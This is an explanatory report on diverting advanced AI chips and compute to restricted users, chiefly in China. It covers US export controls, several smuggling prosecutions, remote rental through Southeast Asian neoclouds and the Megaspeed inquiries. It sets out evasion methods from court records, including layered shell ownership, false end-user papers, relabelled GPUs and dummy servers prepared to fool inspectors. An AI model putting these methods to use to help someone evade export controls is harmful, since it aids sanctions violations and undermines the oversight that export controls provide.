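# Diversion of AI compute and model access through front companies and weakly governed jurisdictions

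## What does it mean to divert AI compute or model access?

Training and running large AI models takes specialised chips, chiefly the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs for data centres. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, has restricted sales of the most powerful of these chips, above all to China. When it tightened the restrictions a year later, BIS (2023) said that models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of advanced weapons, and that China wanted the chips in order to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies. AI developers also set their own rules about who may become a customer.

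Diversion means moving a controlled good or service to a user, place or use that the seller or the law did not authorise. It includes smuggling, but it can also happen without anything crossing a border in secret. A server that is delivered to the address on its export papers and stays there for years has still been diverted if the named buyer was acting for someone who could not lawfully have bought it. An American chip in a Chinese data centre, on the other hand, may have arrived legally. The news aggregator Head Topics reports in *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

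### Chips, rented computing power and closed models

Holding the hardware gives the most control. The owner of a server can train a model on it, or run any open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), for as long as the machine lasts and without anyone monitoring its use. After the sale, the seller can withhold little except repairs and support. The owner does have to house and power the server. Nvidia rates its H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, at up to 700 watts, so the chips in an eight-chip server can draw 5.6 kilowatts, before cooling.

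A customer can run the same calculations on rented chips without owning them. Lawyers call this remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity there. The data centre's operator can cut the customer off, and knows how many chips the customer used and who paid. But a customer that trains a model on rented chips can copy out the finished parameters and keep them after the lease ends, so for training, renting is closer to owning than it looks.

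Whether such renting counts as diversion has been an open legal question. BIS used to advise that a company supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules because it shipped nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. A US rule of November 2026 now requires a licence for large-scale supply of this kind. BIS also maintains that the practice had been unlawful since 2023, a position that National Law Review mocks as sleight of hand. Rentals from before the November 2026 rule are therefore better described as disputed than as proven diversion.

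A closed model is one that customers can use only through its developer's service or a partner's. They send requests and get answers but cannot access the model's parameters. This is the cheapest of the three to obtain, since it needs no hardware, and the easiest to lose, since the developer can log requests, refuse them and close the account. The customer can keep only the outputs, but training another model on them, called distillation, transfers part of the closed model's ability. US export rules barely restrict this kind of access. They once controlled the export of closed models' parameters, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule revoked that control. The limits on who may use a closed model come mostly from the developer's terms of service and from sanctions law, so a person who opens an account under a false identity will often have broken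 a contract but no export rule.

### How US export control follows a chip abroad

Under export controls, a seller must get a government licence before sending a listed item to a listed place or recipient. American rules are unusual in how far they still apply after the item has been exported. Sending a server from California to Chile is an export, sending it on from Chile to Peru is a re-export, and handing it to another company inside Chile is an in-country transfer. Any of these steps can need a US licence, even when neither party is American. The rules also cover many chips made outside the United States with American technology.

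Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the end user, the party that will actually use the item. Since November 2023, a seller of AI chips has needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) has its headquarters in Macau or a country in BIS's Country Group D:5, wherever the buyer itself is located. Exporters began to wonder whether this requirement still applied after BIS stopped enforcing a later, broader rule, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

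Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) points out that BIS has never settled whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, so it is unclear how the license requirements apply to a joint venture between, for example, a Chinese firm and a Brazilian one.

Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries. BIS copies it from a State Department list that governs the weapons trade, so nothing about AI decides who is on it, and Haiti and Zimbabwe stand beside China. On the table in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, as it stood in August 2026, the group had 22 members:

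- **Africa:** Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Zimbabwe
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Afghanistan, Burma, China, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, North Korea, Syria
- **Europe:** Belarus, Russia
- **The Americas:** Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua, Venezuela

It is doubtful whether Syria is still in the group. The State Department took it off its arms embargo list on 1 October 2026, but Steptoe's *Important ITAR Update For Syria* (2026) reported that BIS had made no matching change by the middle of that month. Under a note to the BIS table, the State Department's list prevails where the two differ, which would leave 21 countries. Membership changes fairly often. BIS (2026) removed Cambodia in February, and allAfrica's *USA Delists Ethiopia From Arms Embargo, Reversing 2021 Tigray War Time Ban* (2026) reported in September that Ethiopia had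 left the State Department's list. For export purposes China includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so the rules always name it separately. Associated Press' *US removes Syria from arms export ban* (2026) gives a figure of seven countries, but it counts only those whose requests for American weapons the State Department refuses as a matter of policy.

An export that needs a licence may still get one. BIS applies a presumption of denial to most advanced chips bound for D:5 countries or for companies based in them, but it considers some less powerful chips for China case by case. It also requires licences for other countries. The 2023 rules raised the number of countries covered to 43, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), to stop goods from reaching China through third countries.

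### Total processing performance

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a single measure of computing power, total processing performance or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the computation in neural networks. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. Chips usually perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes the results comparable. If a chip has several processors, its TPP is the sum of theirs.

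Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second for the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros. The BIS rule uses the rate without it, which is 1,979. Nvidia counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so MacTOPS is 989.5 and the result is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same result because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. Using the advertised figure would give double the correct value.

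The main control begins at a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has more than three times that. A second test covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. BIS added this test in 2023 to stop designers from selling chips that fell just short of the earlier limits.

TPP can also describe a whole data centre. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies above 12 million TPP, which TechCrunch estimates is roughly 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

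### Front companies and the people behind them

A headquarters test depends on how well the seller knows who owns the buyer. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) gives the usual definitions of shell and front companies. It is a joint study by FATF, which sets international standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units. It defines a shell company as one with no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business or employees, and a front company as a working business that appears fully legitimate but serves to disguise illicit finance. In export control, "front company" has a wider meaning and covers any company that buys or rents in its own name for someone who stays hidden. That can be a shell company or a trading firm with a warehouse and many honest customers. The beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately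 owns or controls a company, whatever the register shows, whereas an ultimate parent is a company.

An invented case shows how these terms fit together. Alder Compute, a Chilean company with a small data centre near Santiago, orders servers containing H100 chips. Birch Holdings, a Seychelles company that has only a director and a mailbox, owns all of Alder's shares. Cedar Systems, a software firm in Shenzhen, owns Birch, and Cedar's founder, Ms Lin, owns 70 per cent of Cedar. Birch is a shell, Cedar is the ultimate parent, and Ms Lin is the beneficial owner. The order needs a US licence because Cedar has its headquarters in China, even though the servers are going to Chile and will stay there.

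So far nobody has done anything wrong. Chinese firms may own Chilean subsidiaries, holding companies are ordinary, and if Alder discloses its link to Cedar, the seller can apply for the licence and wait for a decision. Now suppose that Birch's director is also registered as its shareholder but privately holds the shares for Cedar. Alder is now a front and still needs the licence, but a seller who checks the registers finds only a Chilean company, a Seychelles company and a private individual with no visible link to China. The seller would have to look for other clues, such as who pays for the servers and who logs in to them.

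The FATF and Egmont study of 106 cases found that shell companies were a key feature of schemes to hide ownership and that front companies appeared less often, according to Hamblin's (2018) summary, *FATF and Egmont publish beneficial ownership Bible*. Most owners combined several layers of companies with professional intermediaries who exercised control for them. The cases were detected financial crimes, so the proportions may not carry over to chips, where a buyer has to take delivery of heavy equipment and a company with real premises is more useful.

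*Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025) reported that BIS also warned in September 2025 of new foreign companies created to evade its Entity List, a register of firms that need a licence for controlled American goods. But changing owners does not by itself make a company a front. After the United States listed the telecoms company Huawei, Huawei sold its Honor phone brand in 2020 to a group that included the Chinese government. A congressional report called this an example of restructuring that was "potentially" meant to get round US restrictions. Honor is a real manufacturer with a known buyer, and as of September 2025 it had never been on the Entity List.

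### Weakly governed jurisdictions

The term "weakly governed jurisdiction" covers a wide variety of territories whose authorities lack the law, capacity or will to control trade, companies or armed actors within them.

In some weakly governed jurisdictions, such as Libya, Somalia and Sudan, the state does not control its own territory. All three are among the seven countries whose American arms-embargo entries the State Department tied to United Nations resolutions in its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* update. A customs post there may answer to a militia. Such places matter most for armed groups, which operate in them. They are poor sites for a large cluster of AI chips, because 750 H100s can draw more than half a megawatt without interruption and need cooling and repairs.

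A country can be well governed and still not enforce foreign export rules. Customs officers outside the United States have no duty to uphold an American licence condition unless their own government has made a similar rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and threatens consequences for any country that tolerates evasion. Few people would call Singapore badly governed. The list reflects an American view of where chips are diverted, and most of the imports that attracted attention in those countries appear lawful.

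Places that keep company ownership secret play a different role, because the goods don't need to pass through them. In the Alder example, the Seychelles provided a company and a closed register, but no servers went there. Such a place can have honest courts and competent police and still break the paper trail between a buyer in one country and an owner in another. Egmont Group attributes much of the problem to how easily anyone can form a limited company and layer it with others.

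### Who seeks diverted AI resources

Almost everything on the public record about diverted AI chips concerns commercial and state-linked users in China. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer in a smuggling case. In November the United States put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on its trade blacklist over alleged diversion to China. Both are accusations, and Head Topics reports no conviction or admission. Chinese companies have a clear commercial motive, since they want to train and sell competitive models but face limits on what they can buy.

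Armed groups are a small part of this record so far. They may have little need for diverted chips, since a group that wants a model to write or translate text can download an open-weight one and run it on ordinary equipment. Investigators may also have missed transfers of a handful of chips because they have been looking at large shipments. The public evidence is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

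The headquarters test does not suit such groups either, because a militia usually has no registered parent company. The law instead covers them by name. The notes to the BIS country table refer to separate Treasury embargoes on foreign terrorist organisations and other designated persons, which apply to a group wherever its members are.

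## How have front companies obtained restricted AI chips?

The public prosecutions over smuggled AI chips all concern hardware bound for China, and none involves an armed group. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, the American cases had a total of 14 defendants by 1 December 2026 and had produced guilty pleas, some judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. Taiwanese prosecutors have brought another case in the port city of Keelung. Much of the detail is still allegation from indictments and criminal complaints. Guilty pleas are admissions, but only by the people who entered them.

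### Janford Realtor

Janford Realtor, LLC, a company in Tampa, Florida, made no property deals despite its name. In the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors allege that its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used it as a front from September 2023 to November 2025. They say it bought Nvidia GPUs in the United States, which were then sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

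The chips came through ordinary sales channels. Brian Raymond, another defendant, ran a distributor in Alabama that held a licence to sell Nvidia GPUs, according to Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware identified the firm as Bitworks and reported that it had acquired the hardware legally. A sale between American companies inside the United States is not an export, so the distributor needed no export licence to supply Janford. If prosecutors are right, the offence lay in what the defendants knew about where the chips would go next.

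Prosecutors count four exports. In the first two, 400 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Maruccia wrote in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that at least 50 H200s had got through, but the Justice Department lists those 50 among the goods it intercepted and is seeking their forfeiture. Tom's Hardware valued the trade at $3.89 million, which the department describes as the amount wired from China to fund it.

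The group allegedly falsified paperwork, invented contracts and lied about where the goods were going. The department did not say what first led its agents to Janford, but anyone who handled an order could see that the company's name did not match its cargo. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reported that Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney, asked why a Tampa realty firm was sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors charged Ho, Li, Raymond and a fourth defendant, Jing Chen, in November 2025. EconoTimes still described the case as an allegation a year later.

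### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

Hao Global LLC, near Houston, is the only front in this group whose owner has admitted the smuggling. Alan Hao Hsu founded it in 2014, but according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, it sat inactive until October 2024, when Hsu began buying H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. The company worked from a vacant office suite and used a fake address. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported that Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called it a shell company with virtually no assets.

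Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence. On 12 November 2024 he travelled to North Carolina to inspect some of them, then sent shipping papers that described them as computer servers. The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong. Other shipments passed through Malaysia.

The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* puts the value of the chips that Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at $160 million. CyberScoop reported that sum as completed sales to Chinese businesses, and Covering Katy reported it as the value of what agents stopped. Both accounts conflict with Ganjei's statement that agents had kept about $100 million worth from going overseas. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, close to the $53 million that Hao Global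 paid its supplier and the $50 million or more that Hsu and Hao Global received by wire from China.

Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, and Hsu was arrested in May. He and the company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Ganjei called the case the first conviction for AI diversion.

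The same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to charges against two men whom prosecutors connect to the Hong Kong logistics company that helped fund Hsu. One of them, Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, allegedly had workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels on GPUs with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The export papers then described the GPUs as generic computer parts. An undercover agent watched the relabelling in New Jersey on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

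Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the mislabelled chips and agreed that they should be told not to mention China. After the authorities detained some equipment, prosecutors say, he led discussions about what story to tell to get it released. Both men were in custody when the Justice Department announced the charges in December 2025.

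### Earthmade Computer

Earthmade Computer Inc. was a technology company in an industrial suburb of Los Angeles, so an order for servers from it would have looked less odd than one from Janford or Hao Global. Agents arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleges that Lui sold the servers to the Chinese government.

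Prosecutors say that Lui and his associates told American manufacturers that the end users were in Malaysia and Singapore. At the time, exporters needed no licence to ship such hardware to ordinary customers there. Freight forwarders then sent the servers on to China. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order for 27 servers with H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million. The packing list gave the destination as Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterwards one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators wrote to a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China.

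Prosecutors also cite bank records showing that in 2024 Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. The payments are odd because a company that sells servers would normally pay its shippers.

Lui faces one count each of smuggling, conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail as a flight risk, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The case is at an early stage, and the Los Angeles Times could not reach Lui for comment.

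Another US complaint, against Zheng, Kelly and English, describes a similar plan with Thai companies as the buyers on paper. The Justice Department alleges that in October 2023 English used the name of one of these companies to order 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained a controlled chip.

### Super Micro Computer and its Southeast Asian customer

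In the largest case, prosecutors allege that people inside Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) helped run the scheme. The company builds servers around Nvidia's chips in San Jose, California. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

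According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as though for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. They then went to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. To get the sales past Super Micro's controls, the defendants and Company-1 allegedly produced records showing Company-1 as the end user.

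Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. The department alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but gives no figure for the other months. Reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount diverted, which goes beyond this allegation. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that the buyer was a Thai company and that the servers went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

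The Wire China calculated in *Inside Job* (2026) that the customer supplied one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025. A compliance officer who stopped its orders would have cut off a noticeable part of the company's revenue.

Super Micro is not a defendant. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies, and that it had put the two employees on leave and dropped the contractor. Its chief executive later argued that the individuals had deceived the company too.

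### How the inspections failed

Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is also accused of managing the auditors' access with Company-1's executives, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

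In August 2025, inspectors recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say that they were looking at non-working replicas in a warehouse Company-1 had rented, and that the real machines had already gone to China. The shipments worth $510 million had left about three months earlier. According to EconoTimes' account of the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

This kind of count only checks the number of servers and their labels, so it can't distinguish real servers from good replicas. Switching them on would reveal the difference. Keeping the servers in storage was also a reason for doubt, because AI servers lose value as newer chips come out, and a company that has paid hundreds of millions of dollars for them has a strong reason to run them.

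The Commerce Department then arranged its own inspection, a post-shipment verification, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that it still has the goods. Prosecutors say a recording from 18 December 2025, the day before the visit, shows Sun and others preparing some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers and labels. They say the dummies then went back into Super Micro's boxes. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

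Surveillance cameras had filmed the preparations, and the Justice Department published stills when it unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. It did not say who operated the cameras, whether the visiting officials noticed anything, or what first drew attention to Company-1. Investigators could use the footage to document the deception, but they may have discovered it another way.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, The Indian Express reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November 2026, but the plea must be older, since Tom's Hardware reported it while Liaw's trial was still scheduled for 2 November. Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him to, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

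Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is next due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Sun has pleaded guilty, but prosecutors still have to prove the case against the other two.

### The Keelung indictment

Prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 over an order for 130 servers containing Nvidia's newer B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China.

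The Taiwanese case has the most detailed account of how buyers were supposed to be vetted. According to Focus Taiwan, buyers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist, supply documents about the end user and intended use, and agree not to resell. For orders of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians also had to inspect the site.

Two men from Flying Tiger Technology allegedly got their company onto the whitelist, by means that prosecutors have not disclosed, to resell servers at a profit. The servers were supposed to go to a site run by Chief Telecom. Prosecutors say the defendants knew that Chief Telecom lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 machines and hid this when they sought Nvidia's approval.

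An engineer could have checked for the electricity shortage. At the H100's rated power, the chips in 130 eight-chip servers would draw about 730 kilowatts, excluding cooling, and the B300 uses more power than the H100. Accounts published so far do not report a verdict in the case.

### Where each scheme met a check

The fronts in Florida, Texas, California, Southeast Asia and Taiwan all passed the seller's vetting for long enough to buy. These cases cannot show how often vetting works, because turning away a suspicious customer rarely leads to an indictment. They do show which facts sellers could have found. Hao Global had been dormant for ten years, and Janford was in a line of business that didn't fit the purchase. Company-1 and the Keelung defendants had more to hide because they needed a believable place to run the servers, and prosecutors say they had to lie about it.

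Payments were often a clearer sign of a link to China than the documents were. Money from China reached Janford's group and Hao Global before the chips left. The supplier was unlikely to notice this. In the Texas case, it dealt with an American company that paid its own bills, while Hao Global's bank could see the incoming transfers.

Shipments were next checked at the border, and some of the confirmed interceptions happened there or shortly before. False descriptions such as "computer servers" or "adapter modules" are meant to mislead officials who read the export papers, and relabelled boxes are meant to mislead anyone who opens the container. But officials had little reason to examine a declared sale to Malaysia or Singapore in advance, because it usually needed no licence. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences for advanced chips going to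 the five countries it names as diversion risks, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. Nearly all the transit countries in the American cases are on that list.

The new requirement adds a review when chips are exported. It does not cover earlier sales within the United States, which is how Janford and Hao Global got their chips. Their suppliers would still have been selling to American companies with American addresses.

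Once the goods were abroad, enforcement depended on the transit country and on whoever inspected the buyer. Malaysia appears in three of the American cases, and in one of them an official there allegedly received the news by email. The inspections of Company-1 were weak because the customer under suspicion controlled the building, knew that visitors were coming and had time to prepare. This is one argument for checking a chip's location by technical means instead of by site visits.

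### How many chips the cases account for

The court records give a mixture of chip counts and dollar values. Earthmade's order of 27 servers for $7.6 million works out to about $281,000 a server, or $35,000 a chip if each server held the usual eight. Using that price to convert between chips and dollars in the other cases gives the following rough totals for hardware that reached China.

| Case | Basis | Approximate chips |
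|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s, alleged | 400 |
| Hao Global | About $50 million, prosecutors' estimate | 1,400 |
| Earthmade | More than $300 million, alleged | 8,500 |
| Super Micro | $510 million alleged, up to $2.5 billion if every server was diverted | 14,500 to 71,000 |
| Keelung | 74 servers, alleged | 600 |
| **Total** | | **25,000 to 82,000** |

Nearly all of the spread comes from uncertainty over Company-1. The conversion probably overstates the number of chips in the Super Micro case, because some of those servers contained B200s, which cost more than H100s. Earthmade's $300 million may include a mark-up, in which case the conversion overstates that number too.

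The table leaves out undetected schemes and the allegations against Megaspeed, so its totals are not estimates of all smuggling. Undetected smuggling could be larger than the amount in the table, and its size cannot be inferred from prosecutions. The shipments that the US government approved for Chinese companies up to May 2026 came to more than ten times the upper total, though the chips and the periods differ.

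### Whether diverted chips are usable without Nvidia

Nvidia argues that smugglers gain little from diverting its chips. After the Janford arrests, its spokesman John Rizzo told reporters that data centres are so large and complex that smuggling chips for them is difficult and risky, and that the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products (Maruccia). Nvidia repeated the point to AP when prosecutors announced the Super Micro case, and after Lui's arrest it called smuggling a losing proposition "legally, economically and technically".

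This must be partly right. Parts in large clusters fail often, and an owner who cannot return them to the manufacturer has to find spares or do without. The buyer also pays for brokers and indirect shipping. A diverted server should therefore deliver less computing per dollar than one bought openly.

Buyers' behavior suggests that diverted servers are useful even without Nvidia's support. If the Super Micro allegations are true, customers in China received half a billion dollars' worth of servers in a few weeks, in a trade that had been running for more than a year. They probably would not have kept ordering machines they could not use. A large technology company also has its own engineers, so Nvidia's refusal of support hurts it much less than it would hurt a small firm with a few racks. Nvidia also lobbies against tighter export controls, and its case is stronger if smuggling is rare and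 futile.

Prosecutors allege that Sun was in a warehouse relabelling dummies for the Commerce Department's visit weeks after Maruccia concluded, in late 2025, that the smuggling had effectively ended. Maruccia reached that conclusion partly because Beijing had reportedly told Chinese companies to stop using foreign GPUs.

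## How can restricted users rent computing power through intermediaries?

A Chinese company can rent computing power on servers that a seller lawfully delivered to Malaysia or Japan and have its engineers log in from Shanghai, so nobody has to smuggle the servers into China. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a scenario in which the chip never moves after it is installed. Customs officers have no second shipment to stop, and an inspector who visits the building will find every machine at the location listed in the export papers.

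National Law Review links the practice to a shift in trade in the mid-2020s, when demand for advanced chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers. Caixin Global (2026) reported in August that Chinese cloud companies and data centre operators were expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The cases on record all concern Chinese companies, or companies suspected of serving them, and none involves an armed group.

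Some users travel to where the chips are. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with data on hard drives to build AI models there. The Malaysian government said it was checking the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

### The chain from chip maker to tenant

A rented chip usually passes through several companies before anyone uses it. Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, which builds them into servers. A neocloud, a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, buys the servers and installs them in a data centre whose owner provides power and cooling. The neocloud then sells computing time to the tenant that runs programs on the servers, either directly or through a reseller.

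| Party | What it supplies | What it can learn about the next party |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chips | The server maker's orders, and the end customer's name if it asks for one |
| Server maker | Servers | The buyer's name, delivery address and stated use |
| Data-centre owner | Space, power, cooling | The neocloud's lease, its racks and its electricity use |
| Neocloud | Computing time | Its customer's name and payments, the number of chips in use, and where logins come from |
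| Reseller | Computing time bought from the neocloud | Its own customer's name and payments |

Each company's contracts name only its direct suppliers and customers, so the chip maker, which has the most power over supply, knows the least about the tenant. A neocloud that sells through a reseller may see every login by the tenant's engineers without having a contract that names the tenant. The data-centre owner can measure the racks' electricity use but cannot tell whose model they are training.

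A reseller can be in the chain for ordinary reasons, such as having local sales contacts or being willing to take on the credit risk. One company can also fill several roles, and in the simplest arrangements the server owner deals directly with the tenant.

### Who owned and ran Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore neocloud, is hard to classify because it rented chips to Chinese customers, which most companies thought was lawful, but investigators suspect it also sent chips to China.

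Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). In March 2023 it took its present name, and all its shares went to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who became Megaspeed's managing director that month. By November 2023 she had left the board, and her shares had gone to a company owned by a Singaporean businessman, Tan Yong Pong.

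HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations* names Megaspeed's owner as Swiftdata, a company registered in Singapore in October 2023. The two companies have the same office address and the same two listed officers.

The last transfer came in November 2023, just as the US headquarters test took effect. A seller who checked the register after that would have found a Singaporean owner and no obvious reason to apply for a licence. The timing does not establish a motive.

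The register did not reliably show who ran the business. US officials interviewed Huang as Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, about 19 months after she disappeared from the list of directors. The company says she left on 30 August 2025. In May 2026, Culper Research quoted an employee as saying that Huang was "actually still our boss". Culper is a short seller, a firm that profits when share prices fall, so it had a financial interest in damaging claims. But Singapore's police also concluded that Huang had given inaccurate information to play down her role.

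### Megaspeed's growth

Megaspeed's total assets rose from $33 million at the end of 2023 to almost $3 billion a year later. Its revenue rose from zero to $294 million, and it lost $20 million. According to HeadTopics' account of the filings, the company spent only $844,555 in cash on investing activities in 2024. If so, it must have acquired most of its new assets on credit or under leases, and whoever financed the hardware had a strong reason to know who would pay to rent it.

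The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed had quickly bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products, most of them from the US branch of a Chinese company. When reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office, they found two employees. Bloomberg later used customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia to count Megaspeed's imports. According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg's total was at least $4.6 billion, or around 136,000 chips, from 2023 to November 2025. More than half were of the Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100 and H200. Megaspeed's customers included Alibaba.

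Bloomberg also found a gap between the data-centre capacity that Megaspeed declared and the hardware it imported, Tom's Hardware reported. At the H100's rated 700 watts, 136,000 chips would draw about 95 megawatts before cooling, and Blackwell chips need more. A load of that size should be visible in electricity contracts. The gap could mean that some chips had left the region, were in storage, or were in buildings that Megaspeed had not declared.

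Malaysia's trade ministry is investigating whether Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary that rents data-centre space, diverted AI chips. Speedmatrix does not need a permit to import the chips, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Exporting them has required a permit since July 2025, and the ministry says it never issued one. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported, although the ministry had not finished its investigation.

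### The Megaspeed investigations

The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Its investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but US authorities have not announced any charges against Megaspeed.

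Singapore's police and customs service started their own inquiry in February 2025. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* gives the Home Affairs Ministry's explanation of why it has been slow. Several companies, including Megaspeed, had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so sending the servers on to China would not by itself have broken its law, though lying about their destination on a Singapore declaration could have. To prove that a company had lied, the police needed records from the country the servers came from and from wherever they ended up.

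The ministry says that Super Micro, which had supplied servers, gave "limited cooperation", and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI brought limited information.

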